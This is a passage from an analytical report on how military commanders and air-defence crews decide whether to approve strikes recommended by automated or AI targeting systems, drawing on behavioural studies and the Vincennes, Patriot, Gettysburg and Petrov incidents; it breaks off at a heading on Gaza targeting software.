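Ellsberg considered this behaviour deliberate and orderly, and proposed a rule to describe it. For each option, the person takes a weighted average of the expected result on their best estimate and the worst expected result. The more they trust their best estimate, the more weight they give it. In the earlier case, where *C* = 3*B* and *p* lies between 60% and 95%, the expected-value rule favoured striking and the worst-case rule favoured holding fire. Under Ellsberg's rule, the captain strikes only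 if she gives her best estimate more than about 71% of the weight. If she has never seen the software work at dusk and gives that estimate a weight of only 60%, she holds fire.

In experiments on ambiguity aversion, people tend to prefer drawing from a bowl with known odds to drawing from one with unknown odds. This is an imperfect model of the decision to authorise a weapon, because holding fire has unknown odds too. Ambiguity aversion makes an operator refuse only if she thinks of holding fire as the option with known odds.

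Ambiguity aversion applies more directly to a choice between sources. Suppose the captain knows from long experience that her scout is right 75% of the time, but is only guessing that the software is equally accurate. If she dislikes ambiguity, she will prefer the scout. Her preference would look like algorithm aversion, but it would disappear once she saw a good test record for the software.

There is little evidence from soldiers. *Neural valuation of rewards and punishments in posttraumatic stress disorder* reports on fewer than 60 combat veterans who chose between gambles. Those with worse symptoms of post-traumatic stress tended to be more averse to ambiguity when they faced losses. The correlation was modest (−0.30), and the choices did not involve targets.

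### When every option looks bad

Some people neither approve nor refuse. They keep going over the options when no further useful information is available, so they act too late or never. Power and Alison call this "decision inertia". These people know that delay is dangerous, but thinking about the consequences keeps them deliberating.

In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues observed 194 people from 14 agencies, including the police, fire service and military, during a two-day simulated disaster. Agencies talked to each other less when a decision had no deadline, involved many agencies or lacked a clear common goal. They gathered redundant information internally instead of agreeing on what to do. These conditions arose during the exercise, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the particular problems the teams faced.

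If the findings carry over to targeting, a headquarters that must decide some time this week whether to activate an autonomous weapon is at greater risk of inertia than the captain who has two minutes to decide about one truck. The headquarters has no fixed deadline, and its lawyers, intelligence staff and allied liaison officers may want different things.

The threshold formula gives striking an advantage of (*p* − *p*\*)(*B* + *C*) over holding fire. If *C* = 3*B*, the threshold is 75%, and at *p* = 77% striking is better by only 0.08*B*. The choice is hardest when the two options are almost equally good, but choosing either one quickly then does little harm on average. Inertia can do much more harm, because a third option, such as reversing the convoy behind a ridge, may expire during endless deliberation.

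*Conflict*, a thesis on hard choices in the armed forces, says that psychologists had done little to study inertia in soldiers. In *Colliding sacred values*, Shortland and Alison (2019) developed a theory of hard choices from interviews with soldiers who had fought in places such as Afghanistan and Iraq. Shortland, McCusker and colleagues (2023) later ran an experiment, reported in *Avoidant authority*, that gave 234 US Army soldiers eight scenarios, five of them military, in which either choice could do harm. Each scenario contained two decisions between an action that advanced the goal and an option that avoided hurting anyone. The researchers told soldiers to imagine being either a company commander or the more senior battalion commander. In many laboratory studies, people with power act faster and more boldly, but the researchers expected the opposite here because a commander with more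 power also gets more of the blame.

The results only weakly support the researchers' theory. Assigned rank had no detectable effect on soldiers' choices. In military scenarios, soldiers who felt more powerful avoided action slightly more often, but a 20-point increase on the 100-point power scale would raise a soldier's chance of avoiding action only from 50% to about 53%. The paper also reports that higher rank made decisions feel harder, but that estimate appears to apply to a soldier who scores zero on a questionnaire about avoiding decisions. At the average score of 10.7, the published coefficients imply almost no difference between ranks. The researchers attribute the pattern to accountability, which they did not measure.

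Soldiers barely differed from one another in how often they avoided action, whereas differences between scenarios accounted for about 16% of the variation. This suggests looking at the situations in which commanders have to decide, since the experiment gives little sign of a reluctant type of soldier whom an army could identify and retrain.

### Errors that people forgive less in machines

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and to choose, with money at stake, between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake, and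 tended to think that people, unlike the model, could learn from experience.

Some of this harshness can be reasonable. If one scout mistakes a sprayer for a gun, another may not, but if the captain's software makes that mistake, every convoy with the same software could make it that afternoon. One software error is therefore stronger evidence of future errors. That is a reason to check how often the fault occurs, but Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rejected a model even after seeing that its overall record was better.

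These forecasters were not soldiers. The Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence, and the preference grew with expected collateral damage. This could mean that they hold machines to a harsher standard, but it could also mean that they simply believe analysts are right more often. The drone experiments could not test whether people judge machines' errors more harshly, because participants never learned during the task when the robot was wrong. A proper military test would show officers the same errors from software and from analysts, then compare how far their trust in each fell.

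### Guilt after a machine kills

A person may also refuse because she fears having to live with a mistake. Such a mistake could cause moral injury, which is lasting damage to someone's conscience after they commit, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Its signs include guilt, shame, loss of trust and self-harm. Researchers usually distinguish it from post-traumatic stress disorder, in which fear is more central.

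Alexander (2025) argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* that operators may feel responsible for killings by autonomous weapons, although several writers expect these weapons to reduce moral injury because fewer soldiers would kill in person. A company commander bears a moral burden for what marines do even though he or she cannot control each shot, and Alexander thinks that someone who launches a weapon could feel the same about its choices. Soldiers also become attached to the robots they work with, which could strengthen this sense of responsibility.

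Alexander calls the argument a theoretical exploration and describes research on the subject as sparse. The argument is about how operators feel after an attack, and none of the studies described here tested whether expecting those feelings makes them less willing to authorise one. The definition of moral injury also covers failing to prevent harm, so a captain who holds fire and then watches a mortar hit the convoy could suffer it too. Fear of guilt gives her a reason to refuse only if she expects to feel worse about the farmer than about her own soldiers.

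### Careers, lawyers and headquarters

Besides these private fears, commanders face formal consequences for their decisions. International law can hold a commander criminally responsible for war crimes by subordinates if she knew or should have known about them and did nothing. An honest and reasonable mistake about a truck is not a war crime, but it can still lead to an investigation and hurt her career. Shortland and colleagues cite a simulated counter-terrorism exercise in which accountability led police officers to focus on protecting themselves and their careers instead of saving lives. The exercise was a simulation with police, so a similar shift among military commanders is only an inference.

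Unclear rules add to commanders' exposure. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in the short document and finds little practical guidance on when a commander may use such a weapon. Commanders therefore cannot be sure beforehand that investigators will accept their judgement as appropriate. Deveraux wants the military to set out the requirements in advance, including certified staff and planned limits on place, time and targets.

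Reviews reduce approvals because a proposal can fail at any stage. Suppose five people must all agree to a strike, and each would approve 95% of sound proposals and 40% of unsound ones. If their decisions are independent, about 77% of the sound proposals and 1% of the unsound ones get through. Adding a reviewer is worthwhile only if the unsound proposals they stop would do more harm than losing the sound ones they reject or delay until they expire.

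Reserving approval for senior leaders has a similar effect. Deveraux warns that if only the Secretary of War or a regional commander could release an autonomous weapon, it would become a strategic weapon that units seldom used. He proposes keeping approval for the most controversial systems, such as those that operate deep in enemy territory, at division level or above, and letting brigades or battalions release others. The forecast is plausible, but he gives no count of requests that senior officers refused or received too late.

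Political exposure matters most outside open war. A US warship near a disputed reef in the South China Sea could start a crisis by firing at the wrong aircraft. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, describes the tolerance for error there as extremely low. The possibility of escalation is part of *C* in the threshold formula, so a commander who demands more certainty near the reef than in a declared war is not necessarily timid.

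Unfamiliarity should also make commanders hesitate, particularly if nobody has shown them a system's test results. Deveraux quotes Anthony Pfaff, who directs the institute that published the monograph, as saying that an explainable system may deserve more trust than a merely accurate one, because an explanation lets commanders adapt their controls as conditions change. Yet organisations that want a system's output badly enough will evidently use it without test results. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that an official at the AI company Anthropic worried most that the company had never validated its model for compiling target lists. A former senior military official told the outlet that the government's use of such tools was becoming "a journey of discovery".

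### Pressures to approve

Time pressure is the most obvious influence, and it can push people either way. Alison and colleagues cite research in which it made people take more risks and act more readily, but did not always make them more accurate. In the convoy example, a deadline could make the captain tap "engage" because she has no time to examine the image. But if nothing happens until she taps, running out of time has the same result as refusing. A deadline favours approval when accepting the recommendation is quicker than checking it, and refusal when several people must approve.

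The harm from time pressure may grow over repeated decisions. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that officers who repeatedly defer to software under time pressure lose practice in making their own judgements. They draw on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it, and present no experiment. If they are right, an officer's approval decisions could get worse over time even if the software stays the same.

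Demand for targets grows as a war goes on. The former official quoted by Washington Technology said that after about two weeks a force has worked through its prepared target list, and commanders start asking how fast staff can generate more. Meeting that demand by loosening the alarm setting can add mostly false alerts. In the earlier table, moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds 112 alerts, of which only 31 (28%) are for hostile objects, although the average for all alerts is 50%. A commander who sees only the average could approve a batch of new targets that are mostly mistakes.

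The prospect of blame for failing to prevent an attack also pushes people to approve. In the 1991 experiments, some participants who treated silence as no better than lying said the witness had a duty to speak. A convoy commander has an explicit duty to protect her troops, so people may forgive her inaction less readily than a bystander's. If the tablet displayed a warning, the record of it will make her look worse. With hindsight, an inquiry will examine the one warning that preceded the attack and may overlook the fifty false ones before it.

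Sharing responsibility can push people to refuse or to approve. Alison and colleagues explain that each member of a large team feels less ownership of a problem, and they expected this to reduce action. In a targeting process that continues unless someone objects, less ownership should lead to fewer objections and therefore more strikes. For example, an analyst may assume that the commander will check the target, while the commander assumes that the analyst already has. The five reviewers in the earlier calculation would then hardly be independent, and they would stop far fewer than 99% of unsound strikes.

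In work on weapon-control displays in the 2000s, Cummings described a "moral buffer" that works through emotional distance. A display can replace a person with an icon, and a recommendation lets the operator feel that the machine made the decision. Both could make killing easier to approve. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s are consistent with this, since fewer participants were willing to give what they believed was the strongest electric shock when the victim was in the same room. However, his participants were civilians, and they had no software to hold responsible for the decision. Alexander doubts that distance protects operators, who may watch the result on a high-definition screen from another continent. Both positions could be right if the buffer makes a strike easier to approve but does not protect the operator afterwards, which would be the worst combination for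 the operator.

Overconfidence can push people to refuse or to approve, because it strengthens whichever answer they already favour. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. ScienceBlog reports that military officers and civilian officials were both overconfident. An overconfident captain who thinks a truck is armed will put *p* too high and strike too readily. If she thinks it is harmless, she will put *p* too low and dismiss a good warning.

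### When the screen shows one option

All these pressures act on a commander who can see her options. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that software often filters out the alternatives before she sees them, so she can only approve or reject the one target that remains. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander can still see the alternatives.

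He describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras when a man in a simple disguise left by a side exit with his head lowered. The software did not recognise him, so it ranked that camera below others. An analyst later rewound the footage by hand and identified him by his uneven walk. Software that hides weak matches can therefore hide a real threat as easily as an innocent explanation.

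Leaving out an option can do more harm than a wrong choice among the options offered. In the earlier example of 100 trucks with calibrated scores of 80%, striking all of them gave a net gain of 20*B*, while waiting for a second sensor gave 66*B* if no armed truck opened fire in the meantime. A captain whose tablet offers only "engage" and "reject" may correctly choose "engage" every time and still miss most of the 66*B*.

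Talbert points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. Career incentives can have the same effect when a headquarters rewards speed and penalises hesitation. His article offers examples and reasoning rather than a controlled comparison, but a simple experiment could give officers identical evidence, vary which alternatives the screen displays, and count wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

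### Who takes the blame?

When an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The person who is blamed shields the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes over the design of the systems they were using.

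A commander who expects this treatment and cares only about blame will strike when *p* exceeds *m*/(*m* + *h*), where *m* is the blame she expects for a mistaken strike and *h* is the blame she expects for wrongly holding fire. If *m* is three times *h*, her threshold is 75%, whatever the actual harms.

A machine's recommendation can move that threshold in either direction. If the tablet recorded a warning and she ignored it, *h* may triple, which lowers her threshold to 50%. If investigators would also excuse a mistaken strike because she followed the approved system, *m* shrinks and the threshold falls further. But if investigators would say that she alone pressed the button and should have known the software's limits, *m* may double, which raises her threshold to 86% if *h* is unchanged. An organisation that blames operators for any bad outcome, whether they followed the machine or rejected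 it, raises *m* and *h* together. That may leave the threshold where it was and make her want someone else to decide.

Good records could improve on this. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that an AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, often more objectively than a person under stress. Such a record gives investigators evidence for holding a commander to account, but it could also protect her by showing that the screen hid the relevant camera. If the log records only her click and the machine's score, it will make her look more responsible than she was.

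Wetzel (2022), in *'Killer robots' are coming. Is the US ready for the consequences?*, proposes reducing *m* directly. He argues that an extensively tested algorithm with 99% certainty or more should justify a strike and absolve the commander of criminal accountability. The strength of this proposal depends largely on what the 99% measures. If a system detects 99% of armed trucks and correctly clears 99% of harmless ones, its alerts are right only half the time on a road where one truck in a hundred is armed. An exemption based on that test result would protect a commander who struck on every alert, even though half the trucks hit would be harmless. The exemption would be easier to defend if the 99% were the probability that the specific target was lawful, given the conditions at the time.

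### Will commanders be too reluctant?

Some military writers think the pressures to refuse will outweigh the pressures to approve, and that commanders will leave useful autonomous weapons switched off. Montgomery makes this case through a fictional attack on an American destroyer near a Chinese-held reef. The ship's Aegis air-defence system can fire automatically, but for this peacetime patrol the captain has set it to wait for an operator's permission. By the time the crew sound the alarm, they have less than five seconds left, and the missiles hit. Montgomery blames a navy used to "disciplined restraint", a phrase for the rules she served under in the Strait of Hormuz, where Iranian speedboats often harassed US ships.

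The story identifies a real weakness in requiring human permission, but it doesn't show that the captain chose badly, because it includes the ship lost by waiting and leaves out the patrols on which automatic fire would have hit something harmless. Suppose an attack comes on one patrol in 10,000, automatic mode raises the ship's chance of surviving an attack by 50 percentage points, and it fires by mistake on one patrol in 100,000. Over 100,000 patrols, automatic mode saves five ships and causes one mistaken launch. It is the better choice only if a mistaken launch does less than five times the harm of losing a ship. If a mistaken launch could bring down an airliner or start a war with China, the captain's setting may well be right. In wartime, with an attack on one patrol in ten and otherwise the same assumptions, automatic mode saves 5,000 ships for each mistaken launch.

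Montgomery's argument is stronger for the change from peace to war. That change may come without warning, and crews who have spent years trusting human judgement over the machine would have to start trusting the machine within seconds. A captain could be right to require permission on every peacetime patrol and still be slow to drop that requirement when the danger rises.

Other advocates describe the drawbacks of delay but do not measure reluctance to authorise weapons. Wetzel warns that a valuable target may escape while a unit waits for an order to fire, though he also expects autonomous weapons to kill civilians and friendly troops. Deveraux predicts that requiring high-level approval would limit the weapons' use. Neither compares the good opportunities commanders refused with the bad ones they avoided.

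There is good reason to expect hesitation in some settings, but nobody has shown that commanders in general are too hesitant. The Australian trainees ignored the labels in their experiment, but those labels were wrong half the time. The Israeli personnel's lower approval of AI-based strikes does not show how many of the refused strikes were sound.

The opposing argument is that commanders are right to hesitate when they don't know how reliable a system is. DKI APCSS states that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using a weapon, but does not require the weapon to have intentions. If a system's behaviour in a given place is not predictable enough for that, a commander who refuses to use it there is complying with the law rather than showing a bias. On this view, anyone who calls a commander too reluctant must first show that she had adequate evidence about the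 system and still refused.

Following that argument can leave a weapon's reliability unknown indefinitely, because a weapon that nobody uses builds up no operational record. A navy could gather some of the missing evidence without taking the risk by running the automatic mode on ordinary patrols with the launchers disabled and recording what the system would have fired at.

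## What did people do when automated defences gave an unclear or false picture?

Air-defence crews have worked with automated systems for decades, and some have shot down the wrong aircraft. Investigators then compared the recorded data with what the crews said they had believed. Their reports describe decisions people made in real danger, with more at stake than in an experiment.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

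On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense published the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, with his superiors' comments, as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

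Fogarty's team analysed tapes from Aegis, the combat system that tracked aircraft and controlled the ship's missiles. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily from 900 to 13,500 feet inside a commercial air route. Its transponder replied to Aegis only in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. But one operator's separate display briefly showed a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner had not sent this code. The operator had left his query aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner departed, and a military aircraft on the ground may have replied.

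The report contradicts the common story that Aegis had identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment". An operator labelled the track "unknown – assumed enemy", as standing orders required for aircraft coming from Iran. After the Mode II report, another operator wrongly tagged it as an F-14, and the large screens displayed that label.

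Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing, which suggested it was an airliner. Fogarty concluded that if the captain, Will Rogers, had relied on Aegis data alone, he "might not have engaged".

Most of the crew in the combat centre accepted that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. In roughly the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, the sailor coordinating air-track information reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his console would have shown it climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him, and the large screens Rogers was watching could not display altitude.

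Navy medical experts told Fogarty that this could be a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they are sure is happening. Several of the crew also recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but Fogarty traced one of these memories to about 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling through that height.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gun battle, in which one of his two guns had jammed. He had intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off while his crew sent more warnings, and the ship launched its missiles when the aircraft was 10 miles away. The airliner never answered the warnings. Its pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear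 which aircraft they were meant for. An airliner could easily stay silent in these conditions, so the lack of an answer was weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims, though the officer they say they told did not remember hearing this. Their captain judged the aircraft no threat because of its course relative to his ship, the F-14's capabilities against ships, the absence of radar emissions and past experience. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

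Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by American personnel. He pointed to stress and lack of time, and held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle. His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crowe doubted that the reports had determined the decision to fire, because an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship would still have been a possible attacker without them. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

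If Crist was right, the crew mainly misjudged *p*, the probability that the aircraft was hostile. Crowe's account implies that accurate altitude reports would not have saved the airliner, because Rogers's threshold for firing was low enough for an unidentified aircraft to meet it. We cannot tell from the record which account is correct, because Rogers testified only that altitude was one piece of information among many. Crist did order a correction to the rule that labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

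The crew's false picture also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor.

### Patriot batteries in the Iraq war

In the Vincennes case, the crew's reports were wrong even though the system's data were sound. Fifteen years later, a US Army crew accepted a false classification from a Patriot air-defence system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the incident.

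On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar picked it up. The battery sent an encrypted query to the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder and got no reply. The transponder had probably lost power, a fault that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

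Patriot's software compared the Tornado's flight path with programmed criteria and displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was known to have. The crew believed a missile was coming straight at them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Ministry of Defence calls this operation "autonomous" because the battery had no link of its own to headquarters, but the crew launched the Patriot missile themselves.

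The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing codes and the Tornado's faulty transponder. The crew had followed their rules. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. The crew's excessive trust fits the definition of automation bias, but it came from their training as much as from any personal failing.

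Patriot crews also shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined both cases and found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. Such a design would suit heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

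Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The crews also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes, although this was only one mistake for every 20,500 sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles and the crews had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements.

The overall record would still have been a poor guide for the crew that shot down the Tornado. It implies that 82% of engagements were correct, but all the correct ones were against ballistic missiles. The Board's summary mentions no real anti-radiation missile, so a crew who saw the symbol for one had much less reason to believe it than the 82% figure suggests.

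The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. But people had decided to fire on the Tornado, and their control did not help because they had little information to check the symbol against. A psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that the human aspects of automation are "often the most difficult to resolve". Ten years after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still considered Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

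### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times. On the night of 21–22 December, hours after the carrier's jets had struck targets in Yemen, the cruiser fired at two of the jets as they returned.

Several sources of information were failing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF system had been faulty for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it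 only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

The ship's system listed both jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew came to treat them as Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Neither article specifies whether a person or the software first made that identification. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed and that Link 16 and IFF were working.

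That second belief made the missing replies look much more alarming than they were. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft for every hostile object, and hostile objects never reply to an IFF query. If 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a contact that doesn't reply has an 83% chance of being hostile. If a fault stops half of the friendly aircraft from replying, the chance falls to 17%. An operator who does not know about the fault will still put it at 83%.

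The Gettysburg fired two missiles about a minute apart. The first destroyed an F/A-18, whose crew ejected and survived, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship's crew targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave any order to hold or cease fire.

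U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes what happened to a lack of joint training, weak cohesion in the strike group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, where the crew did not challenge mistakes firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. One Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and another put the Navy's spending on Aegis fixes at more than $55 million.

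The investigators still held the ship's captain responsible. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged the decision against all the information available to the captain, whereas Fogarty had judged Rogers only by the available information he was using. Rogers would have looked worse by the later standard, because consoles a few steps away showed the correct altitude. States' declarations on the law of targeting contain a similar distinction between information "reasonably available" and "actually available". A captain cannot be sure beforehand which standard investigators will apply.

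### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also describes the incident and cites sources who said that one of the pilots was shot down again over Iran about a month later.

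On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Pitas and Lang (2026) report in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that the US military's preliminary assessment attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. This would make it air-to-air friendly fire rather than a mistake by a ship or ground battery.

These facts do not show what the people who fired saw on their displays or how much they relied on software, so neither incident is evidence of too much or too little trust in machines.

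### Stanislav Petrov's refusal

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the Soviet Union's early-warning service when its satellite system reported an American nuclear missile launch, followed by four more. The alarm was false, and an encyclopaedia article, *Stanislav Petrov*, attributes it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov had to decide whether to report an attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to consider their response. He could not order a nuclear strike himself. He treated the warning as false, although the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), says protocol required Petrov to report it.

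He later gave several reasons. His training had led him to expect an all-out attack, so five missiles seemed far too few. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar could not have detected the missiles immediately after launch, so that evidence would have become useful only after several minutes.

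The small number of missiles could justify considerable doubt even if the system was usually reliable. Suppose Petrov had thought an attack and a fault equally likely, but expected the system to report so few missiles in only 2% of attacks and in half of all faults. The chance of a real attack would then fall from 50% to about 4%. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that a real attack would rarely be so small. If American planners had favoured small opening strikes, that assumption would have led Petrov to dismiss a real one.

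According to the encyclopaedia article, Petrov said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. A mistaken nuclear response would have been so harmful that doubt alone could justify waiting, though waiting would have left Soviet leaders less time to act if the attack was real. His refusal may not have been entirely deliberate. He recalled that he only had to pick up the phone, "but I couldn't move".

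The evidence about his reasons comes from interviews he gave years later, when he knew he had been right. Unlike the evidence in the naval and Patriot cases, it does not come from an inquiry that could check memories against recorded data. The Vincennes crew's recollections show how unreliable such memories can be.

### Overriding good data and accepting bad output

The table compares the four cases with enough public detail. The last column lists information that contradicted the belief that an attack was under way.

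| Case | Time to decide | Machine's output | Human response | Contrary information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 min 40 s | Correct altitude, with the crew's false label | Reported a descent and fired | Altitude on nearby consoles; the Sides' assessment |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 min | False missile classification | Accepted it and fired | A wider air picture at headquarters |
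| Gettysburg, 2024 | Two launches about a minute apart | Friendly jets marked "unknown" | Took them for missiles and fired | Friendly tracks on the strike group's display |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | False launch warnings | Rejected them | No missiles on ground radar |

Ordering the crew to trust the machine more might have helped on the Vincennes, where the altitude data were correct. But the Patriot crew had received much the same instruction, and it contributed to two deaths. Telling crews to be more sceptical of the machine might have saved the Tornado, but it would have given the Vincennes crew another reason to believe their colleagues' false reports over the data. Each crew needed to know which parts of its information were reliable at that moment.

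Petrov and the Vincennes crew both interpreted new information according to their expectations. The crew expected an Iranian attack and reported that the aircraft was descending when it was not. Petrov expected any American attack to be enormous, so he dismissed a warning of a small one. He was right, but strong expectations do not always protect against false alarms. A better reason to approve of his decision is that he had specifically predicted what an attack would look like, and the warning did not match. The Vincennes crew could have tested their belief in the same way by checking whether the aircraft was descending.

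In all three shootdowns, someone nearby had better information or was likely to have it, but it did not reach the decision-maker in time. Crew members on the Sides who thought the aircraft was a pilgrim flight did not convince even others on their own ship. The Patriot battery had only a relayed link to headquarters. The Gettysburg's strike group noticed friendly tracks where it had thought there was a missile, but only as the cruiser was firing. Better communication could therefore have prevented some of these errors without making any crew generally more or less willing to fire.

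More time would have helped only if it brought new information. On the Vincennes, checking a console would have taken seconds. The Patriot crew could have learned more by letting the Tornado continue its descent, but waiting would have been dangerous if it had been a missile. Petrov had time to wait for the ground radar because the missiles, if they existed, were still many minutes from their targets.

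### What accident inquiries leave out

The systems in these cases mostly followed rules that people had written, so investigators could examine Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad. A mistake by a machine-learning classifier would be harder to trace. The published accounts also do not describe any crew weighing a percentage like the 80% on the captain's tablet, so they are better evidence about time pressure, training and communication than about how people interpret uncertain scores.

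Selection bias is a larger problem. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they seldom examine cases where a crew correctly fired or correctly held fire. The Defense Science Board counted nine Patriot engagements against real missiles, but someone who read only the inquiries into Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns would learn of two engagements, both mistaken, and might conclude that crews should never have trusted the system.

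Even that count leaves out the false alarms that crews rejected, so we cannot tell from the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft how often crews accepted bad output. If crews rejected no false alarms, they fired in response to every one they faced. If they rejected 198 and fired only in these two cases, they stopped 99% of false alarms.

Accidents can also follow a failure to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, which had not fired on it. The Navy then revised its rules to emphasise that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and Fogarty listed the attack among the influences on Rogers's decision. A navy that responds only to its most recent disaster may make the opposite error more likely.

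Petrov's correct refusal was recorded, but it became famous because the possible consequences were so extreme. Most correct refusals end with an aircraft flying on and nothing to investigate, though some may still appear in routine logs. The exhibits in Fogarty's inquiry include an analysis of challenges and warnings to aircraft during the month before the Vincennes fired. Records like these could show how often crews let an unclear contact pass, which studies of shootdowns alone cannot.

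## What do Gaza, Ukraine and Iran show about approving AI-generated targets?

The naval and Patriot crews tracked a few aircraft at a time. In Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, armed forces have used newer software to find, rank or pursue targets, sometimes thousands of them in a few weeks. No public inquiry has examined how people approved these targets as closely as Fogarty examined the Vincennes. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists' interviews with unnamed officers and from companies that sell the systems.

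### Lavender and Gospel

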